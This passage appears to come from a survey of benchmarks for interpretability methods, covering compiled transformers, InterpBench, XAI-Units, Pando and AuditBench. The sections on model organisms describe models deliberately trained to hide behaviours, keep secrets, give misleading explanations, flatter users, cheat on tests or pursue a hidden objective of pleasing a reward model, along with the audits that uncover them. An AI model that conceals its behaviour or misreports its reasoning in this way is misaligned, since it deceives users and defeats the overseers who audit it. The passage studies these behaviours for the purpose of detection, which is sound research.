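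However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero. Each variable also has its own directions in every layer, even if only one layer uses it, so there is no superposition, where features share dimensions. The features line up with the coordinate axes, so a researcher can read them off without a featuriser. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need. A method could do well on such a network by exploiting these properties.

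Compression makes the networks somewhat more realistic, but the known circuit may no longer be correct afterward. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a network that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to. The compressed network seems to have stored the position as a single number instead, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

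### Training a network to match an algorithm

The second approach starts with interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, developed to build useful structure into networks that still learn from data. Researchers first choose an alignment $\Pi$, which says which part of the network $\mathcal{N}$ should play the role of each variable $V$ in an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. They then perform the same interchange intervention on both and penalise any difference between the outputs:

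$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{A}, V, x, x'),\ \mathrm{II}(\mathcal{N}, \Pi(V), x, x')\big).$$

As before, $x$ is the base input and $x'$ the counterfactual, but here $\mathrm{II}$ returns the whole output and not just the predicted token.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden neurons are

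$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1, which happens only when both inputs are true, so it computes AND perfectly. In the algorithm, $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. We can test this by running the network on the base input (0, 1) and replacing $h_1$ with its value from the counterfactual input (1, 0). Both variables in the algorithm are then true, so the algorithm returns "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false".

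There are 32 such interventions (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two neurons). The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update raised the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusted the output layer, which brought the accuracy to 100%. In general, a loss of zero guarantees that the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every aligned intervention.

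### How unaligned nodes escape the loss

This guarantee covers only the nodes in the alignment. Gupta and colleagues show the problem with the function $3x + 2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds up its three nodes, and training produces

$$n_1 = 3x, \qquad n_2 = x + 2, \qquad n_3 = -x,$$

where $n_1$ is the aligned node. The sum is always $3x + 2$, so the network makes no mistakes. With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual of 5, swapping $n_1$ gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17. This is $3 \times 5 + 2$, as the algorithm predicts. But swapping $n_2$ gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9, when a node outside the circuit should have left the answer at 5. The loss misses this because training never intervenes on $n_2$.

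Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss, which Gupta and colleagues call the strictness loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_x,\ \mathrm{II}(\mathcal{N}, U, x, x')\big),$$

where $U$ is a node outside the alignment and $y_x$ is the correct output for the base input. It penalises the gap between 9 and 5. A third term is the ordinary loss on the network's answers without any intervention.

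The strictness loss still lets an unaligned node contribute a constant. The network could learn $n_1 = 3x$, $n_2 = 2$ and $n_3 = 0$. Replacing $n_2$ with its value from another input would then change nothing, because it has the same value on every input, but deleting it would make every answer wrong. The loss also constrains unaligned nodes only on the kinds of input used in training.

### InterpBench and the limits of its guarantee

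*INTERPBENCH* contains 86 small transformers trained in this way. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs for tasks such as reversing a list or removing repeated tokens. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The last model implements a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. Most compiled networks have one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues used up to four so that some heads would lie outside the circuit and a method could wrongly include them.

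The 16 main models were trained until they scored 100% on validation data for both interchange intervention accuracy and a strict version of it, which measures how often the output stays the same when an unaligned node changes. Many of the later models fall just short of 100%. For example, a model that counts how often each token occurs scores 99.62% on the strict measure.

Unaligned nodes often had large effects in models trained without the strictness loss. In the main models, which were trained with it, swapping any single unaligned node changed at most 9% of a model's outputs, and usually none. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, some components outside the published Mary-and-John circuit have larger effects than some components inside it.

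Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their strictly trained models were by comparing them with networks trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the "fraction of x" program, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between their model's weights and an ordinary network's was 0.16, against 6.87 for the compiled version. They also ran ACDC, a method that prunes connections with little effect, on all three kinds of network at a range of thresholds, and recorded how accurate each network remained without the components that ACDC rejected. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracies of the strictly trained models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. The results are encouraging, but the "ordinary" networks, like the others, were small and did only one task.

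The circuits seem less reliable under interventions that were not used in training. Setting a single unaligned node to its average value had almost no effect, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) sometimes had a large effect. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median unaligned node changed 75% of the outputs. This would happen if the nodes contributed a constant value, which averaging preserves but zeroing removes. Most of the suspicious nodes did vary little, but Gupta and colleagues could not explain all of them. They note that zero ablation is widely regarded as unreliable, but accept that their circuits may not be entirely accurate.

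Replacing all the unaligned nodes with their averages at once did more damage. For the "fraction of x" model, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% were within 0.25, a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1. Classifiers kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Some of these known circuits would fail the faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues used, which holds everything outside the circuit at an average.

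One reason may be that training intervened on only one unaligned node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that such nodes could learn to back each other up, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. They instead included each unaligned node in each intervention with 50% probability. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the later models.

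When these models are used as ground truth, the choice of intervention can change which circuit scores best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the known circuits in ten of these models with altered circuits of the same size. The known circuits reproduced 97.33% to 100% of the models' answers on new inputs when activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the network. But in a model that swaps neighbouring numbers, a faithfulness score based on zeroing activations ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers than the other circuit.

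### Which circuit discovery methods find the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods on the 16 main models. They varied the setting that controls how many connections each method keeps and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

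| Method compared with ACDC | How it works | $p$-value | $\hat{A}_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by node | Learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, by edge | Does the same for connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Smooths the estimate by combining gradients from ten points | 0.099 | 0.555 |

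$\hat{A}_{12}$ is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues count values above 0.71 as large and values between 0.56 and 0.64 as small.

ACDC clearly outperformed plain edge attribution patching and node-level subnetwork probing. It also outperformed edge-level subnetwork probing, but by a tiny, though statistically significant, margin. ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable.

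Gupta and colleagues report using the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test for their $p$-values, but with 16 models per method and an $\hat{A}_{12}$ of 0.541, that test would give a $p$-value of about 0.7. The reported values look more like those of the paired Wilcoxon test, which compares two methods model by model and can therefore detect a small but consistent advantage.

These results differ from earlier ones that used circuits found by hand as the answer key. In those, subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reported that attribution patching, a gradient method, did better than ACDC. The known circuits are a better standard than the hand-found ones, but training the models to contain them may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly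 because they had trained the models to 100% accuracy. This could explain why plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing did badly, although the integrated-gradients method still performed adequately.

### Unit tests for input attribution

Input attribution methods can also be tested against known answers. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one simple kind of behaviour, and compared them to the unit tests programmers use to check one piece of a program at a time. In the basic case, the correct attribution for an input is the change in the output when that input is set to zero, much as *FunnyBirds* measures a part's importance by removing it. For AND and OR, where zero isn't a valid input, the correct attribution divides the change in output among the inputs that would have to flip. The table gives the mean squared error on six of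 the tests, where lower is better.

| Behaviour of the network | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| A category changes another input's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
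| A value of zero carries information | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

The first three methods work backwards through the network from its output, and the other three run it on altered inputs. Several failures have a clear cause. Input × gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the output, so an input of zero always gets an attribution of zero, even when the zero is important, as it would be for a heart rate. When one input cancels another, the gradient vanishes and the gradient-based methods assign both an attribution of zero. KernelSHAP and LIME approximate the network with a linear model, which works poorly when the network is far from linear.

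Knowing exactly what a network computes doesn't settle how much credit each input deserves, so other failures depend on how the benchmark's designers chose to divide it. Suppose that salary affects a credit score differently for older and younger clients. The benchmark measures the effect of the age category after setting salary to zero, when the category no longer changes anything, so the correct attribution for age is always zero. Shapley sampling removes the inputs in both orders and shares the credit between them, so it scores lower for an answer that seems just as reasonable.

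One test also showed that the widely used Captum library implemented DeepLIFT differently from the way the original paper recommends. Some inputs in that test have no effect on the predicted probabilities and should get no credit, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. It applied a normalisation step at a different point from the recommended one, and moving the step reduced the error to zero.

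### What small networks can show about large ones

One objection is that these networks are too simple. Each *INTERPBENCH* model does a single task, while a language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks. Mueller and colleagues, who later included a model of this kind in *MIB*, also note that tasks with hand-crafted circuits are relatively simple.

*XAI-Units* offers some direct evidence for the objection. Integrated gradients had no measurable error on five of the six tests above. The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and checked how much credit each method gave to that word. On the version trained to respond most reliably, integrated gradients scored 0.04, the lowest of five methods, while removing one token at a time scored 1.00. Integrated gradients averages gradients along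 a straight line between two inputs, and there may be no meaningful halfway point between two words.

Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is still useful for ruling out methods, because a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network won't give faithful results in a large one. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

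This seems right if the small network is easier in every way that matters to the method, but it isn't always. Tiny gradients, for example, make a network harder for gradient-based methods. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because their models have too few features for the results to mean much. A failure is therefore strongest as evidence when researchers can trace it to the method itself, as they could when input × gradient failed on inputs of zero.

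Anders and Garriga-Alonso later trained models in which several known circuits share one MLP, hoping that its neurons would become polysemantic and so provide a fair test for SAEs. They did not check whether the neurons had become polysemantic.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the circuits from 84 *INTERPBENCH* models and set them the harder task of explaining what each of the 163 components does, with the original programs supplying the correct answers. This setup largely avoids the memorisation that Haklay and colleagues found with famous circuits, and Khan and colleagues left out the Mary-and-John task for that reason.

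The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the correct role from five labels for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Describing a component's role in words was harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 0.59 out of 1, although it identified the overall task in 83% of cases. The stronger models usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more often went wrong when designing or running experiments to test them.

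Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. This suggests that the agents' skill carries over to ordinary models to some extent, but the correct explanations are less certain here because the circuit came from a published analysis rather than a program.

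## Models trained to follow a known hidden rule

The networks with known circuits described so far are small, and most do only one task. To get ground truth about an ordinary language model, researchers can instead fine-tune it to follow a rule they have written, without specifying which components should implement it. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. A method does well if its output helps someone identify the planted rule or predict the model's decisions.

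Knowing the rule is less informative than knowing the circuit, but it suits one of the main practical uses of interpretability, auditing models whose descriptions of their own behavior may be missing or false.

### When asking would have been enough

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes a language model trained to judge car purchases by fuel economy alone. When prompted for a reason, the model answered "no, because the mpg is 35". An auditor who can question this model and also look at its SAE features will probably identify the rule better than one who sees only a handful of its decisions, and the SAE may get the credit even if it contributed nothing. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

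In tests on models trained to keep a secret, how well interpretability tools appear to work depends on the methods they are compared with. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), asking directly never revealed the secret word and adversarial prompts worked at most 17.5% of the time, while readouts of the model's activations did notably better. In the later *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), white-box tools again beat a baseline that used only inputs and outputs, but they did worse than prefilling, a black-box method in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

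Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the examples of the model's decisions, $V$ any explanation it gives, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Write $A_{\text{without}}$ for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from the examples, the explanation and the new input, and $A_{\text{with}}$ for the highest it could reach if it also had the tool's output. Then

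$$A_{\text{without}} \;\le\; A_{\text{with}} \;\le\; A_{\text{without}} + \sqrt{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)/2}.$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output tells someone about the answer when they already have the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve the best possible predictions.

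The proof considers the best predictor, which always picks the likelier answer. If it assigns probability $\eta$ to "yes", it is right with probability $\tfrac12 + |\eta - \tfrac12|$. The tool's output can raise this accuracy only by changing $\eta$, and the average gain is at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the change in terms of information.

The bound is less useful when the information is small but not zero. By the formula, 0.005 nats, under 1% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer, still allows a gain of up to 5 percentage points. The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor may miss a pattern in the examples, and a tool that points out the pattern will raise the predictor's score without adding information.

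### How Pando plants and tests a rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five numeric. The rule is a decision tree, which checks a series of fields and ends in "yes" or "no". A tree of depth $d$ checks the same $d$ fields on every path, with $d$ ranging from 1 to 4.

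The researchers trained the models in three ways to control what a black-box auditor can learn by asking. Some models learned to follow each answer with the true reason. Others learned to give a reason from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer only yes or no. There are 20 models for each combination of topic, depth and type of explanation.

The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples written in about 1,000 styles, and kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of validation inputs. In the test, GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs, the model's answers to them, and the output of at most one tool run on the same inputs, then writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs, and the main score is the share it predicts correctly.

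The other score is field F1, which compares the fields named in the inferred rule with those that affect the model's decisions. It gives credit for finding the right fields even when the thresholds are wrong.

### A tree with three questions

One of the car models follows a tree of depth 3 over colour, horsepower and drivetrain. A path through such a tree might ask whether the car has front-wheel drive, then whether it is white, and then whether its horsepower is above some threshold. Other paths can ask in a different order and use a different threshold. The tree contains seven questions and has eight possible endings, so ten random examples supply little more than one per ending. Five of the ten were:

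| Colour | Horsepower | Drivetrain | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 365 | Front-wheel | No |
| White | 436 | All-wheel | No |
| White | 206 | All-wheel | No |
| White | 439 | Front-wheel | Yes |
| White | 536 | Front-wheel | Yes |

GPT-5.1 also received importance scores for each field, computed from gradients. Averaged over the ten examples, drivetrain scored 14.15, horsepower 12.39, colour 7.68 and year 6.28, so the three correct fields ranked highest. But GPT-5.1, which had been instructed to start with a simple rule, left out horsepower and answered that the model answers yes if and only if the car is white and has front-wheel drive.

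This rule fits all five cars in the table. So does "at least 438 horsepower", but that rule was wrong on two of the other five cars. The rule GPT-5.1 chose correctly predicted 75% of the model's answers to new inputs. Both fields in it were correct (a precision of 1), but it included only two of the three correct fields (a recall of 2/3), so its field F1 is 0.8.

This example comes from an enhanced version of the test in which GPT-5.1 also saw the model's stated reasons. The model had not been trained to explain its answers, but it sometimes revealed part of its rule, as in "yes, because the drivetrain is FWD".

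### Which tools improved the predictions

The table gives average results for the main test, in per cent. Relevance patching refines gradient attribution by changing how the backward pass treats certain operations. The logit lens translates activations from intermediate layers into words, and circuit tracing builds a graph of the features that lead to the output.

| Given to GPT-5.1 besides the examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, faithful explanations | Accuracy, misleading explanations | Field F1, no explanations |
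|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any white-box tool. When the explanations were false, asking was slightly worse than using the examples alone, and GPT-5.1 named the decoy fields more often than chance. Relevance patching gave the best results in the other two conditions. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing scored within about two points of the baseline, with the largest difference for circuit tracing, which scored 2.3 points below it.

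Relevance patching helped most when there were three examples instead of ten, scoring about 10 points above the examples-only baseline in the conditions without truthful explanations. At depth 4, nearly every method scored between 57% and 61%, including a simple program that copies the answer from the most similar example. Relevance patching still had a higher field F1 at that depth (56.7%, compared with 34.0% for the examples alone), so it was identifying relevant fields that GPT-5.1 could not turn into a working rule.

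Another simple program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. It has no access to the model's internals, yet it scored 77.1% when there were no explanations. When the explanations were misleading, it scored 78.5%, only 0.2 points below relevance patching.

The program has the advantage of knowing that the rule is a tree. Still, its success shows that the ten examples contain information that GPT-5.1 missed, so some of the apparent benefit of relevance patching may come from making up for GPT-5.1's poor use of the examples. The field scores are better evidence that relevance patching helps. Without explanations, the voting program's field F1 was 68.0%, about ten points lower than that of relevance patching.

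### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

To find out what the tools were detecting, Zhong and colleagues converted their outputs into importance scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on the field, on its value, and on whether the model's rule used it, the only one of these factors that gives information about the planted rule.

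| Tool | Share explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE features, ranked by distinctiveness | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The average relevance-patching score for colour was 10.0 in models whose rule used colour and 1.8 in the others. The logit lens barely distinguished the two groups, with scores of −3.7 and −4.2. The descriptions of SAE features mostly showed only that the prompt was about cars. They often mentioned a car's condition whether or not the model's rule used it, and the version ranked by distinctiveness never mentioned colour.

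Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model decides, while the other tools mostly show how it represents the task. The results fit this conclusion, but they cover only the versions of the tools that were tested. The SAE scores count how often a feature's automatically written description mentions a field, so a useful feature with a poor description would score low. The SAEs were also trained on the model before it was fine-tuned. The researchers tried mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, partly to keep the models closer to what the SAEs had learned, but this did not help.

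The benchmark also suits gradient methods because every relevant fact appears in the prompt under its own name. If a rule depended on something the prompt only implied, such as whether a user seemed inexperienced, there might be no particular word for these methods to identify. They can fail even when the word is explicit, as in the *XAI-Units* test, where integrated gradients assigned almost no importance to the trigger word. Pando's gradient tools may have done better partly because they take gradients at the real input, whereas integrated gradients averages them over points between two inputs.

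### Audits without a list of fields

Pando's auditor knows the ten fields in advance, whereas a real auditor may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. In a blind audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), human teams examined a model with a hidden objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the objective was to please a reward model, which grades answers during training, and SAEs were among the tools the teams used to uncover it. Three of the four teams succeeded. However, once the participants know the answer, they can't repeat the test with a different tool.

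*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of the single model. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety.

The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods. One used only examples of evasive replies. The other, KTO, also penalised replies that disclosed the behaviour, and it produced models that were harder to audit.

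The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat freely with the model and use one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The auditor makes 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| | Pando | AuditBench | Hidden-objective audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | A decision tree over ten named fields | One of 14 behaviours | An objective of pleasing a reward model |
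| Auditor | GPT-5.1 with ten fixed examples | Claude Haiku 4.5 with free access to chat | Four human teams |
| Score | Correct predictions on new inputs | Whether one of ten guesses is right | Whether the team finds the objective |
| What helped | Relevance patching, or asking if explanations are truthful | Automated black-box prompting | Several techniques, including SAEs |

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools all used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts and return the replies. The best of these reached 58.0% by having the target model continue raw text outside the chat format. The basic versions, in which the agent wrote each prompt itself, did no better than chat alone, so the benefit came largely from automating the prompting.

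White-box tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Adding a direction associated with honesty to the activations reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

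In some cases an internal tool did point the agent to the right subject. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features that referred to AI governance. It found it 15 times with each of two automated black-box tools.

*AuditBench* shows which tools are useful to this agent, but it doesn't isolate the value of internal access. Zhong and colleagues object that it neither controls what models reveal about themselves nor limits the number of black-box queries. An automated prompting tool could run up to 100 prompts per call, while the SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 prompts. Pando's fixed set of examples makes the comparison fairer, but it also prevents the auditor from choosing each question based on the last answer, as a real auditor would.

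### Planted and natural rules

If fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leaves unusually obvious traces, a method that finds a planted rule may not find one that a model learned during ordinary training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* reports that one training choice biased a model's activations towards its secret, which made white-box tools look unrealistically effective.

Black-box tools can benefit in a similar way. In *AuditBench*, having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of attempts when the model had been trained on documents, possibly because it reproduced similar text. A model that had acquired the same behaviour naturally might have no such text to reproduce.

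Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the tools' success depends on the way a quirk is trained into a model. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The tools' success still varied widely between training methods, and their ranking changed with the quirk and the tool. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one model family where they tried it, so chance is probably not the main explanation for the variation.

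The most realistic method tested altered part of the data in a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding the quirk afterwards. It often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Another method trained new models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models.

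This is good evidence that current benchmarks can make interpretability look easier than it is. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and even the realistic method only approximates natural learning.

Planting a rule can also make interpretability look harder than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training had damaged Pando's models. In a sample of 80, chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a language model could usually tell the models' reasoning from the original's. The researchers retrained all 80 on the same rules with preference pairs, which preserved more of the original abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat Pando's poor result for the logit lens as final.

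Training may also not plant exactly the rule that researchers intended. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 *AuditBench* models passed a preregistered check for the intended behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B did. The comparison with Qwen3-14B suggests that the 13 models were the smaller Qwen versions, not the Llama models behind the main results.

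Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had taught some models to write the user's next message as well as their own. An auditor who correctly reported this habit would have been marked wrong, because the answer key did not include it. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

### The tool and its reader

A score based on an auditor's success also depends on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". In one case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and SAE features pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent had a tool for making the model continue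 raw text, it never used the tool.

Results can also vary when the same reader repeats the analysis. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran relevance patching five times on the same Pando model, with a tree of depth 3, and the inferred rules ranged in accuracy from 47% to 87%. On a model with a single question, all five runs were perfect. This randomness matters less for Pando's averages, which cover hundreds of models, but a single audit of a complicated model could easily be misleading.

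Better instructions for the reader seem to help only a little. Zhong and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours improving how GPT-5.1 received and used the tools' output. After 78 experiments, accuracy was only one or two points higher than with relevance patching alone. A more capable reader might gain more, and Sheshadri and colleagues likewise expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

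Researchers can partly avoid the problem by scoring a tool's output directly. Zhong and colleagues tested whether each tool's importance scores alone could separate the fields in the rule from the other fields. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, relevance patching averaged 0.90 and the SAE variants 0.50 to 0.51. Direct scoring removes GPT-5.1 from the measurement, but it requires a list of candidate fields, which is available in Pando but not in an open-ended audit.

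### Predicting a decision without explaining it

Even with a perfect reader, these benchmarks would not test whether a method has found the mechanism. Pando's tree-voting program predicts fairly well without describing the model's internals. Relevance patching can indicate that fuel economy matters, but not how the model compares 35 miles per gallon with its threshold or which components make the comparison. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store the rules as explicit trees, and the 30 parity networks showed that networks can implement the same rule differently.

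This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a model favours one country's interests. It matters more to someone who wants to remove the behaviour or be sure it won't reappear under untested conditions. These scores could also undervalue a method that describes the mechanism correctly but in terms the reader can't use to make a prediction.

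## Faithfulness to the model's computation

A faithful explanation has to match the computation that produced a decision. Predicting the decision, as Pando's tree-voting program did, is not enough. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

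They also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because they would distrust the wrong answers when they saw punctuation highlighted. But the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its answers, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness.

For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgements of quality and human-written answer keys, which reflect what people think the model should do. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation shows how it made that mistake. Faithfulness therefore differs from task accuracy. A circuit that answers correctly where the full model fails is more accurate but a worse description of the model.

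Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The 30 parity networks are a counterexample, since they gave identical answers using different numbers of units. The assumption is still useful in one direction, because an explanation that implies different outputs from the model's must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs because every explanation is an approximation, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which for circuits is usually done with a ratio.

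### The faithfulness ratio

To test a circuit $\mathcal{C}$, researchers let its components run normally and ablate the rest of the network $\mathcal{N}$. They then measure some score $m$ of the output. *MIB* uses the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the answer that would be correct on the counterfactual input. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

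$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated.

Suppose the intact model scores "Mary" 3 points above the alternative, and that "Mary" falls 1 point behind when everything is ablated. With these invented numbers, the denominator is 4, and three circuits might give the following results:

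| Circuit | Logit difference | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (2 + 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 5 | (5 + 1) / 4 | 1.5 |
| C | −2 | (−2 + 1) / 4 | −0.25 |

Circuit B favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Circuit C does worse than having no circuit, so its score is negative. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative scores as they are instead of raising them to zero, because the sign is informative.

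A faithfulness ratio of 1 doesn't show that the circuit is complete. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. The ideal score is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to do the task. With the two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined, either one alone could score 1 on faithfulness, but it would also score 1 on completeness, the worst result, because the other circuit could still do the task.

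### Two scores from one curve

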